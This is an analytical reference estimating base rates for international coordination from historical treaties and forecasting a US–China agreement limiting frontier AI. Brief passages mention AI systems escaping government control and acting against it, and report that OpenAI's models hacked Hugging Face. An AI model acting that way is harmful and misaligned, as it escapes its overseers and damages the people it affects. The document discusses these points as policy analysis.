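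The experiments show clearly how incentives change, but they are a poor guide to how often governments will cooperate, because the students were equally rich and exposed, and each group could act without persuading a parliament. The finding that uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm is especially easy to misapply to governments, which may disagree about whether a danger exists at all, because every student knew that the loss would be at least €10.

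### How much the features can explain

Twelve cases are too few to show which of seven features separated success from failure. Even if each feature were a simple yes or no, there would be 128 possible combinations, and the record contains at most twelve. If we assigned all seven features to the cases by coin toss, there would be about a 13% chance that at least one feature would match the outcome in ten or more cases, as cost and verification do, and about a 41% chance that at least one would match in nine or more.

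The effects of a high compliance burden and difficult verification are also hard to separate. The Baruch Plan and the International Health Regulations had both, and only the Kyoto Protocol and the biological weapons ban had one without the other.

The same problem affects detailed comparisons. Coe and Vaynman say that SALT I succeeded where the 1964 freeze had failed because satellites had improved. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to changes in the rockets, since by 1970 military missiles sat in silos and no longer looked like space launchers. The Soviet Union had also caught up with the United States in the meantime. Any of these could have been decisive, and we can't tell which was from only two sets of negotiations.

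Every feature has exceptions in both directions:

| Feature | Passed without it | Failed or unproven despite it |
|---|---|---|
| Few key states | Smallpox campaign | Baruch Plan |
| Low cost | INF Treaty | Biological ban |
| Gain from acting alone | INF Treaty | Biological ban |
| Easy verification | Chemical ban | SALT I, Kyoto |
| Penalties or payments | 1963 test ban | 2015 Iran deal |
| Visible shock | Smallpox campaign | Health Regulations |
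| Leadership by a dominant state | COVAX, if Gavi's estimate is right | Baruch Plan |

No single feature is therefore necessary or sufficient. Cost and verification still deserve the most weight, because it is clear why they should matter and some evidence for them comes from outside the twelve cases. The interwar talks and the history of spacecraft are both evidence that verification matters. The case for shocks and leadership depends more on a few famous stories.

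Researchers don't agree on which attempts succeeded. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* lists the biological ban and the limits on missile defence among the successes of arms control. *The Tragedy of Productivity* describes coordination on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as substantial but imperfect. Yet the biological ban failed to secure compliance.

Hindsight distorts the feature ratings too. Cutting CFCs now looks cheap partly because the Montreal Protocol helped bring substitutes to market. In 1969, American officials would have thought a ban on biological weapons required little sacrifice from any country, including the Soviet Union. Ratings made at the time would have contained more mistakes and matched the results less closely than those in the table.

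## Turning the record into base rates

To get a single starting number, a forecaster has to count cases, which means reducing each history to a few plain answers. The table does this for fourteen attempts, the twelve compared above plus the malaria campaign and the 2001 protocol on biological weapons. The answers are this reference's own and condense the verdicts at the end of each case. "Yes?" means an attempt passed in part or probably passed. "No?" means it probably failed or nobody can establish the result.

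| Attempt | Signed or adopted | In force for key states | Largely complied with | Less harm | Still standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (1946) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Malaria campaign (1955) | Yes | No | No? | Yes? | No |
| Smallpox campaign (1959) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Yes | Yes? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Yes | Yes? | Yes? | Yes? | Yes |
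| Biological ban (1972) | Yes | Yes | No | No? | Yes |
| SALT I (1972) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No? | No |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Yes? | No |
| Chemical ban (1993) | Yes | Yes? | Yes? | Yes? | Yes |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Yes | No | No? | No? | No |
| Biological protocol (2001) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Health Regulations (2005) | Yes | Yes | No | No? | Yes |
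| Paris Agreement (2015) | Yes | Yes? | No? | Yes? | Yes? |

The compliance codes assigned to Kyoto and Paris are the most debatable, because neither agreement required the United States, China or India to cut emissions.

The last column sets a strict standard for agreements that were meant to be temporary. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, distinguishes ending an agreement because it has achieved its purpose from ending it because a member wants to leave before it has. Finke found that none of the exit terms in START, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Paris Agreement, the Montreal Protocol and several other agreements set out criteria for ending the whole treaty. Most of the terms deal with a state that wants to leave early. SALT I and Kyoto both ran to the end of their planned terms, and counting that as success would add two to the total for the fifth test.

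Readers could also object to the choice of cases. The earlier sections describe about thirty attempts, but twelve are nuclear arms agreements or proposals centred on Washington and Moscow, so using the full list would give heavy weight to one relationship. Replacing the malaria campaign and the 2001 protocol with START and the polio campaign would add one or two passes on each test, counting probable passes.

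### Success rates from fourteen cases

A strict count includes only the plain "Yes" codes, and a lenient count adds every "Yes?". Dividing successes by cases is risky when there are few cases, since two successes in two tries would give a rate of 100%. A common correction adds half a success and half a failure before dividing. With s successes in n cases:

estimate = (s + 0.5) ÷ (n + 1)

Five attempts pass all five tests on the lenient count, so the estimate is 5.5 ÷ 15, or about 37%. The raw figure is 36%, so the correction hardly matters here.

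The uncertainty around the estimate matters much more. The usual textbook formula for a 95% interval works badly in small samples. For 2 successes in 14, it gives a range from −4% to 33%, even though a success rate can't be negative. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) showed in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that the formula's intervals also contain the true rate less often than they should. With 12 cases and a true rate of 50%, a 95% interval contains it only 85% of the time. For samples of 40 or fewer, they recommend either of two alternatives. One is the Jeffreys interval, which rests on the same assumption as the estimate above. It starts with a spread of possible success rates, gives more weight to those that fit the observed count, and keeps the middle 95%. For 5 successes in 14, it runs from 15% to 62%.

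| Test | Strict: passes, estimate and interval | Lenient: passes, estimate and interval |
|---|---|---|
| Signed or adopted | 12: 83% (62–97%) | 12: 83% (62–97%) |
| In force for key states | 6: 43% (20–68%) | 10: 70% (46–90%) |
| Largely complied with | 4: 30% (11–55%) | 7: 50% (26–74%) |
| Less harm | 3: 23% (6–47%) | 8: 57% (32–80%) |
| Still standing | 7: 50% (26–74%) | 8: 57% (32–80%) |
| All five | 2: 17% (3–39%) | 5: 37% (15–62%) |

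Estimates from the same fourteen cases of how often international coordination works could therefore range from 17% to 83%, before allowing for chance.

### Linked cases

The intervals assume that the cases are independent, like coin tosses, but they aren't. The United States helped lead ten of the twelve attempts in the earlier comparison, the Soviet Union's decline made several agreements possible at once, and negotiators borrowed designs from one treaty for the next.

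Researchers who study schools and clinics have the same problem, because pupils in one class resemble one another more than pupils picked at random. They use a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the cases in a group are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the formula for the "design effect", the factor by which such a study must enlarge its sample to make up for the resemblance. Dividing by it instead gives the number of independent cases that would be equally informative:

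effective number of cases = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For fourteen cases with a correlation of 0.3, this is 14 ÷ (1 + 13 × 0.3) = 14 ÷ 4.9, or about 3.

| Correlation (ρ) | Effective number of cases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 6.1 |
| 0.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 1 |

*Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the case at the bottom of the table for patients, where there is no advantage in measuring more than one member of a group. Even with a correlation of 0.3, a thousand similar treaties would provide only as much information as 3.3 independent ones. One success in three independent cases, roughly the lenient record on all five tests, gives a Jeffreys interval from 4% to 82%.

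Nobody has measured this correlation for coordination attempts, so 0.3 is only an illustration. Some evidence suggests that governments' decisions on treaties are linked. In *Latent influence networks in global environmental politics*, Campbell, Marrs and colleagues (2019) modelled which states ratified which environmental treaties between 1972 and 2000. When they removed one event, the American ratification of the climate convention in 1992, Russia's estimated chance of ratifying the convention by 2000 fell from 85% to about 40%. The model finds correlations and can't prove that one ratification caused another.

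The same study gives a reason not to set the correlation too high. It found that most states influenced few others, most treaties affected few others, and some links were negative, with one state's ratification making another's less likely. The smallpox campaign probably had little to do with the INF Treaty, which had a great deal in common with SALT I. The fourteen attempts come from six fields (the spread of nuclear weapons, rival arsenals, biological and chemical weapons, ozone, climate and disease), so about six independent cases seems a better guess than either three or fourteen.

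### From "ever" to "by a date"

A base rate for whether governments ever sign an agreement is of little use for forecasting the next five years. The next table shows how long twelve of the fourteen attempts took, leaving out the two eradication campaigns, which needed only a vote to begin. The years in brackets count from the first serious proposal.

| Attempt | First serious proposal | Signed or adopted | In force |
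|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | 1946 | Never | Never |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1954 | 1963 (9) | 1963 (9) |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958 | 1968 (10) | 1970 (12) |
| SALT I | 1967 | 1972 (5) | 1972 (5) |
| Biological ban | 1968 | 1972 (4) | 1975 (7) |
| Chemical ban | 1972 | 1993 (21) | 1997 (25) |
| INF Treaty | 1981 | 1987 (6) | 1988 (7) |
| Montreal Protocol | 1983 | 1987 (4) | 1989 (6) |
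| Biological protocol | 1991 | Never | Never |
| Kyoto Protocol | 1995 | 1997 (2) | 2005 (10) |
| Health Regulations | 1995 | 2005 (10) | 2007 (12) |
| Paris Agreement | 2011 | 2015 (4) | 2016 (5) |

The starting years are judgment calls. India called for a halt to nuclear tests in 1954, for example, but formal talks began only in 1958. Counting SALT I from the proposed freeze that the Soviet Union rejected in 1964 would make its wait eight years instead of five. Among the ten that succeeded, the median wait was five and a half years for a signature and eight years for entry into force.

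The simplest way to turn these waits into a forecast is to assume that an unsigned agreement has the same chance of being signed every year. The twelve attempts spent 86 years between them waiting for a signature, counting one year for the Baruch Plan and ten for the biological protocol before they collapsed. Ten signatures in 86 years is a yearly rate, h, of about 0.116. The chance of a signature within T years is then:

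P = 1 − exp(−hT)

For five years, hT is 0.58 and P is 44%. For entry into force, the rate is 10 in 109 years, or 0.092, and the five-year chance is 37%. We can check the assumption by comparing its results with the twelve cases themselves:

| Within | Signed: formula | Signed: actual | In force: formula | In force: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 29% | 1 of 12 (8%) | 24% | 0 of 12 |
| 5 years | 44% | 5 of 12 (42%) | 37% | 2 of 12 (17%) |
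| 10 years | 69% | 9 of 12 (75%) | 60% | 7 of 12 (58%) |

The formula works well over ten years, but its estimates are too high over three. Governments need time to agree on a text and more time to ratify it, so the rate is close to zero at first and rises later. A forecast for the next two or three years should be well below the formula's estimate unless talks are already far along.

The assumption fails over long periods too. It implies that every attempt eventually succeeds, but governments abandoned the Baruch Plan and the biological protocol. The rate can also jump, as it did for the chemical ban when the Cold War was ending, so an average over the whole negotiation would have been too high for 1980 and too low for 1990.

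The rate also differs between kinds of negotiation. *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* (2012) examined 88 regional trade agreements and found that talks took longer when more countries took part. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, studied 168 agreements and found that when an international organisation made the first proposal, talks on security took longer and talks on other subjects were shorter. An agreement between two governments and a treaty open to everyone should therefore have different yearly rates, but twelve cases are too few to estimate each rate well.

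### Efforts that the count misses

Governments seldom open talks they expect to fail, so the fourteen attempts exclude many ideas that officials dropped before proposing them. If there were one such idea for every attempt in the table, the lenient rate for passing all five tests would fall from 37% to 19% (5.5 ÷ 29). This correction is needed when estimating the chance that governments will deal with a newly discovered danger at all, but not when estimating the chance that negotiations already under way will succeed.

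Famous treaties are also over-represented. All ten of the signed treaties in the timing table took effect, a higher rate than usual. The Union of International Associations gives figures for 53 inter-American treaties, of which 43 (81%) had entered into force by July 1984. If that were the normal rate, all ten treaties in a group of ten would take effect only about 12% of the time. Three of the ten nuclear agreements that Washington and Moscow signed never took effect. Most treaties also have fewer members than the famous ones. Among 255 environmental treaties that opened for ratification between 1950 and 2000, the average had 30 members by the end of that period, and the United States had joined 74 of the treaties. Many of them concerned a single region, so low membership was not always a failure, but a typical treaty had far fewer members than the Montreal Protocol.

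The third bias is that states sign agreements to do what they would have done anyway. Only the fourth test corrects for this. Of the twelve attempts that governments adopted, three clearly reduced the harm and five more probably did. With the same small-sample correction, a newly adopted agreement has a 27% to 65% chance of making the world safer than it would have been, depending on whether we count the probable cases. That range is a better guide to a newly signed agreement than the 83% in the first row of the success rates.

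A fourth bias works in the opposite direction, making the strict count miss some successes. An agreement that discourages a government from ever starting a weapons programme leaves little evidence, so the strict count treats it as a failure. The ban on biological weapons could be an example.

### Skill or luck

Even an accurate count would not show whether things went well through skill or luck, and forecasters need to know because skill is more likely to last. The fullest argument about this concerns nuclear weapons. In *How good is humanity at coordination?* (2020), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris describes two reactions to their history. Some people see a long list of near misses and reckless decisions, such as the Soviet "dead hand" system, designed to allow retaliation even if the country's leaders were dead, and conclude that humanity can't be trusted with very dangerous technology.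 Others point out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war or set one off by accident since 1945, and conclude that humanity handles such technology well. Shlegeris leans towards the first view. People who hold it tend to put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 40–80%, compared with 1–10% for those who hold the second.

The post imagines a debate about bets made in 1945. The optimist would have won a bet on how many nuclear weapons countries would fire over the next fifty years. Shlegeris concedes this but expects to have won most bets on whether governments would do particular reckless things. Shlegeris might have given a 30% chance to no nuclear use, and events with a 30% chance happen fairly often. Shlegeris argues that the optimist would have made a worse mistake by giving only 5% to several reckless acts that Shlegeris would have put at 30%. The optimist replies that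 only the first bet is about the outcome that matters, and that writers of the time, such as Bertrand Russell, seemed to think peace much less likely than 30%.

Suppose the optimist gave a 90% chance to no nuclear use. That bet then favours the optimist by 3 to 1. Each reckless act that happened favours Shlegeris by 6 to 1 (30 ÷ 5), while each one that could have happened but did not favours the optimist by about 1.4 to 1 (95 ÷ 70). If two out of six possible acts happened, the whole record favours Shlegeris by about 3.5 to 1. If only one out of ten happened, it favours the optimist by about 8 to 1. The near misses therefore can't settle the matter without a fair list of the reckless acts that governments considered and rejected, which histories of close calls are not written to provide.

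In a comment on Shlegeris's post, David Manheim argues that the pessimist would have lost more of the smaller bets than Shlegeris thinks. Governments agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and SALT, set up inspections, and persuaded Libya, South Africa and several former Soviet republics to give up weapons or programmes. Someone who bet against any such step every year would have won in many years but not all. Manheim admits it is hard to set fair odds after the fact. The coded table supports Manheim on whether governments could reach agreements, but supports Shlegeris more on whether the agreements worked.

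Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, mostly accepts the optimist's side. Shah infers from the absence of really bad failures that something prevents them, even if nobody can say what it is. Shah applies this inference more to accidents than to wars, because almost everyone wants to avoid an accident, while some governments may want a war. Shah would revise this view substantially if COVID-19 turned out to be a biosecurity failure.

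The survivorship argument is a direct challenge to this inference. If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it, so all observers would find a history without one, however likely it had been. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) measures the resulting overconfidence as the true chance of a catastrophe divided by the chance that survivors would infer. If the true chance is P, and observers survive a catastrophe with probability Q, the ratio is:

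η = (1 − P + PQ) ÷ Q

Suppose P is 50%. If only one such catastrophe in ten leaves any observers, Q is 0.1 and η is 5.5, so survivors would estimate the chance at 9%. If Q is 0.9, η is only 1.06 and they would estimate it at 47%, which is nearly right.

Shah argues that the second case is closer to the truth, because a nuclear or biological disaster that killed a tenth of humanity was always much more likely than one that killed nearly everyone, and most people would have survived the smaller disaster to record it. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) treats survivorship bias as negligible before 1960 in its analysis of deaths in war, but adds that the risk of a conflict affecting all of humanity has been considerably higher since.

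People disagree about how to make the correction. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, compares two equally likely hypotheses. If humans are competent, there is a 70% chance that everyone survives, a 20% chance that 5% do and a 10% chance that nobody does. If they are incompetent, the chances are 10%, 20% and 70%. Since everyone survived, an ordinary calculation favours competence by 70 to 10, which raises its probability from 50% to 87.5%. One rule for reasoning about observers gives the same answer. Another considers only what a typical living person would see on each hypothesis. On both, nearly all of the living are in worlds where everyone survived (70 out of 71 if humans are competent, 10 out of 11 if not), so the probability rises only to 52%. *How to Select Observers* (2020) warns that changing the assumptions can completely change such effects, and says anyone who invokes or dismisses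 them should state every assumption.

The absence of a vast catastrophe since 1945 is weak evidence that people have become better at avoiding disaster, because one was unlikely anyway. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts eleven events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's people within a decade, and estimates a rate of about 0.2% a year for events that killed 10%. At that rate, the chance of getting through the 81 years since 1945 without an event of the larger kind is exp(−0.002 × 81), or 85%.

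The absence of any nuclear attack since 1945 is better evidence for the optimists. One bomb on one city would have left almost everyone alive to record it, so survivorship bias can't explain why it hasn't happened. But the reason may be deterrence rather than coordination.

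## Forecasting coordination on AI

No international agreement yet limits how powerful an AI system may be. Governments have signed several declarations on AI and one treaty on how it affects human rights, and the United States and China have made each other a few promises about it.

### Summits, a treaty and the UN

Britain hosted the first summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. In Seoul six months later, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below limits they would set themselves.

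Later summits paid less attention to catastrophe. In Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a statement that about 60 countries, including China, accepted. A year later in New Delhi, more than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration. None of these texts is binding.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Parties must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty does not cover national defence and puts no limit on what a model can do. The United States signed it under President Biden but has not ratified it, and China has not signed.

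In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting of governments, neither of which can make rules. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the heads of two American AI companies asked the Security Council for more in September 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify one another's promises, and after that a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for fast, shared reporting of incidents.

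The same week, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China has also founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

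Britain made the most recent proposal on 30 November 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants governments to agree on a "Manchester Compact" while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. According to the prime minister's office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The United States has already asked the G20 not to govern AI.

### Washington and Beijing

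American and Chinese officials held a formal meeting on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The current talks began in September 2026, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) describes this first dialogue as part of the two countries' trade consultations. Later that week in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both governments confirmed the plan, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives November as the date of the next round. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications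 between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

The Trump administration set limits from the start. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted by Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.)

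The incident channel is only an outline so far. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The governments also have not announced who will staff it or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026). The same article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by Chinese state television, suggested that the November round define "major risk" and settle which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, and what happens to a side that fails to report one.

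Officials had hoped for more from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. In October they were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). Nine days before the meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

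The main result on AI was a spoken promise. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). In China's official account, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but the account omits the military promise, the dialogue and the incident channel (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump warned at the meeting that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

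It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Two days before the leaders met, the governments had not announced a date. On 24 November the Chinese outlet Caixin published an essay by Gilad Abiri with a caption that still described the round as planned for that month. Officials may have met without publicity, or the leaders' conversation may have replaced the round. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

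On the five tests, these efforts have barely got past the first:

| Effort | Signed or adopted | In force for the key states | Complied with | Less harm | Still standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declarations (2023–26) | Yes, but not always by the US | Not binding | Too vague to judge | Unproven | Yes |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Yes | No | Too early | Unproven | Yes |
| UN panel and dialogue (2025) | Yes | Advice only | Does not apply | Unproven | Yes |
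| US–China dialogue and channel (September 2026) | Agreed | Not known to be working | November round unconfirmed | Too early | Yes |
| Promise on military AI (November 2026) | Spoken | Not binding | Nobody can check | Too early | Yes |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed | No | – | – | – |

### How AI scores on the features

The next table rates a binding limit on frontier AI on the seven features used to compare the earlier attempts.

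| Feature | Rating for AI | Similar past case |
|---|---|---|
| Key states | 2 for now | SALT I |
| Cost of restraint | High | Kyoto, for the US |
| Gain from acting alone | Disputed | None close |
| Ease of verification | Hard for software, medium for chips and data centres | Biological ban; nuclear safeguards |
| Penalties or payments | None yet, though access to chips could serve | Ozone trade bans |
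| Shock beforehand | Some incidents, none on the scale of Cuba | SARS |
| Leaders | China and Britain ask for rules, the US resists | Kyoto |

American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, so an agreement between the two governments could cover most of the danger at first. But both would have to give up some of the wealth and military strength they expect from AI, because the same models that could help an attacker also write software and do research. Bessent says American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

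Whether a country benefits from holding back on its own depends on what it fears. A government that doubts it could control a very powerful system has a reason not to build one, whatever its rival does. But if the rival's system would be just as dangerous to everyone, stopping alone would make the country only slightly safer.

Hardware is the easiest part of an AI agreement to verify. Suppose an agreement requires governments to declare any training run of more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. A common type of AI chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 100,000 of them would take about 290 days to reach that threshold. With cooling, they would draw roughly 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes use. Satellites and electricity records could reveal a site that large, and inspectors could count the chips.

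This advantage could fade. Suppose better methods reduce the computation needed for the same abilities by two-thirds a year. After three years, a developer could build an equally capable model in the same time with 3,700 chips and about 5 megawatts, the scale of an ordinary data centre. The declaration threshold would have to keep falling, and inspectors would have to visit many more places.

Software is harder to check. Anyone with access to a trained model can copy the file, and a building's power supply does not show what the model inside can do. Testing the model would show more but could expose trade secrets and military uses. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expected AI to fall in their "dead zone", where agreements are rare. Counting chips avoids part of the problem because it requires no access to the model.

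Nobody knows what level of AI capability would lead to disaster. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, groups stopped cooperating reliably once the threshold was even slightly uncertain, and AI experts disagree about far more than where the threshold is. The shared definition of "major risk" that Yuyuan Tantian suggests would help officials discuss the danger, but it probably would not reduce the uncertainty enough to change what governments are willing to give up.

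### The case that AI resembles the failures

The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan and the 1964 freeze while it was behind in nuclear arms, and China refuses to cap its arsenal today for much the same reason. China could face the same problem with a limit on frontier AI. The United States restricts China's access to the best chips, and its Commerce Department tightened the restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. If both countries froze AI development now, China would be accepting a disadvantage that the United States had helped to create.

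The United States has its own reasons to refuse limits on AI. It rejected the Kyoto Protocol because it expected the costs to exceed the benefits, and the Trump administration describes limits on AI in similar terms. Before meeting Xi in September, Trump wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and claimed that China agreed.

Other countries may also resist. Pakistan, a founding member of China's AI organisation, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Developing countries have made the same complaint about export controls throughout the talks on biological weapons. Clement Delangue, who runs the model-sharing company Hugging Face, told the council that control by a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI. When OpenAI's models hacked his company last summer, the safeguards on closed American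 models blocked its staff from using those models for defence, so they used an open Chinese one.

### The case that AI is different

Two leading developers are asking for international rules, as DuPont did before the Montreal Protocol. Like DuPont, they may want foreign competitors to face the limits they expect at home. Roytburg observes that large, well-funded companies could most easily afford the testing and verification that Amodei and Altman propose. This self-interest makes their support less noble, but it may also make it last longer. However, the AI industry is not united, and while DuPont expected to have substitutes for CFCs, nobody has a safe substitute for frontier AI that would do the same work.

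Chips could also provide the incentive that Kyoto lacked. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, so the United States and its allies could offer them to countries that accept inspections and withhold them from others. The ozone treaty used trade in much the same way. China wants looser chip controls, which gives the United States something to offer. But Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of the chips they are now allowed to buy, because China is trying to build its own. If China succeeds, the offer will be worth less each year.

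Governments also have a reason to limit AI that they did not have with nuclear weapons, because a government could lose control of a powerful AI system it had built, and the system could act against it. Xi mentions human control in almost every statement on AI, and Bessent says the United States has the same aim. If both governments believed that the next generation of models might escape their control, a limit would protect each country from its own developers as well as from its rival.

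Past failures to coordinate are stronger evidence against a broad limit on AI, which would be costly and hard to verify, than against a narrow one, which has better prospects. Like the 1963 test ban, a first AI agreement could cover only what each side can detect from outside, which would mean the largest data centres. AI work might then move to where the agreement did not apply, as nuclear testing moved underground after the test ban.

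### Objections to the comparison

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that forecasts of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact from past impacts and physics, but for extinction from AI they have no similar past events and no agreed theory. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore regard the published probabilities as little more than guesses.

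Their objection is much weaker against forecasts of diplomacy. Nobody has seen AI cause an extinction, but governments have often negotiated over dangerous technologies. The same institutions would negotiate and ratify an AI agreement, under the same temptation to free ride. The objection still applies to adjustments for how AI differs from past technologies, because nobody can measure how much harder it is to verify limits on software than limits on missiles. A forecast should therefore show each adjustment and give a range.

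Narayanan and Kapoor later argued that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread through the economy over decades, and that governments should prepare to withstand misuse instead of trying to stop others from acquiring AI. If they are right, the lack of a binding limit is not necessarily a failure. Their argument is about whether governments need an agreement, and it does not change the chance that governments will make one.

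Critics of the nuclear analogy rightly point out that private companies build AI for thousands of purposes, whereas states built nuclear weapons for one. Software also costs almost nothing to copy, while uranium is scarce and hard to enrich. And experts still dispute the worst dangers of AI, but everyone could see what a bomb did to Hiroshima. An agency modelled directly on the IAEA would therefore miss much of what matters in governing AI.

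The base rates do not depend entirely on that analogy. Five of the fourteen coded attempts concern nuclear weapons. Three of the other nine pass all five tests on the lenient count, so excluding the nuclear cases lowers the estimate only from 37% to 35%.

The choice of analogy matters much more for the speed of agreement. None of the five nuclear attempts produced a signed agreement within four years of the first serious proposal, but four of the seven others in the timing table did. With the small-sample correction, the chance of a signed agreement within four years is 8% if AI resembles nuclear weapons and 56% if it resembles the rest. But of the four quick agreements (the biological weapons ban, Kyoto, Paris and the Montreal Protocol), only Montreal both bound the key states to real cuts and clearly worked.

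### Published forecasts

In 2025, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, gave about a 35% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty on AI by 2030, but only about a 19% chance that both would be party to one. Forecasters may have expected ratification to fail nearly half the time, though differences in the questions' wording or in who answered them could also explain the gap.

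These predictions came before the September 2026 agreement, which shows that both presidents are willing to agree to something on AI. Any resulting increase in the forecasts should be smaller because the Shenzhen meeting produced no published text. A "treaty on AI" could also be much weaker than a limit on frontier models. For example, a signed version of the promise about military decisions might count, even if it restricted nothing that either country planned to do.

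### A worked forecast

The question to forecast is whether the United States and China will sign a binding agreement by the end of 2030 that limits the training or use of frontier AI. An agreement that includes other countries would also count, but an exchange of information or a statement of principles would not.

About four years remain. Four of the twelve attempts in the timing table produced a signed agreement within four years of the first serious proposal, which gives 35% after the small-sample correction. But neither government has formally proposed such a limit. If one does so at the end of 2027, three years will remain. Only one of the twelve attempts produced a signed agreement within three years, which gives a corrected estimate of 12%, while the formula for a constant yearly rate gives 29%. A fair starting point is 20%, between these last two estimates.

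The features then raise or lower the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A 20% chance is odds of 0.25.

| Adjustment | Multiply the odds by | New odds | Chance of signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 0.25 | 20% |
| Two governments are enough, and their leaders meet often | 1.5 | 0.38 | 27% |
| Verification is hard and civilian use is wide | 0.4 | 0.15 | 13% |
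| The US government opposes binding rules | 0.6 | 0.09 | 8% |
| Rapid progress or a serious incident could change minds | 1.5 | 0.14 | 12% |

The second adjustment has the most evidence. Vaynman and Volpe found an agreement in only one of five episodes in the dead zone, but in more than half of the others. Applying those rates directly would multiply the odds by about 0.25 or less. Five episodes are too few to justify such a large change, and chips are easier to monitor than software, so 0.4 is more reasonable. The other three numbers are judgments. The bonus for needing only two governments is small because SALT I and the INF Treaty still took five and six years.

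The forecast depends most on the starting point and the verification adjustment. If serious talks began at once, the starting point would be 35% and the result 22%. If the dead-zone evidence deserves full weight and no alarming event changes minds, the result is about 5%.

Three of the ten nuclear agreements that Washington and Moscow signed never took effect, which suggests that a signed AI agreement would have about a 70% chance of taking effect. The US Senate is a serious obstacle because it must approve treaties by a two-thirds vote. Presidents can sometimes avoid that requirement, as Nixon did with the SALT I interim agreement, which needed only a majority in each house of Congress.

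Of the ten coded attempts that entered into force for the key states, seven were largely complied with on the lenient count. The three exceptions included the two whose terms were hard to verify, the biological weapons ban and the International Health Regulations. An AI limit that relied on counting chips would be easier to verify than either, so 55% seems a fair estimate for compliance.

| Step | Central estimate | Low | High |
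|---|---|---|---|
| Signed by the end of 2030 | 12% | 5% | 22% |
| In force, if signed | 70% | 55% | 85% |
| Largely complied with, if in force | 55% | 35% | 75% |
| All three | 5% | 1% | 14% |

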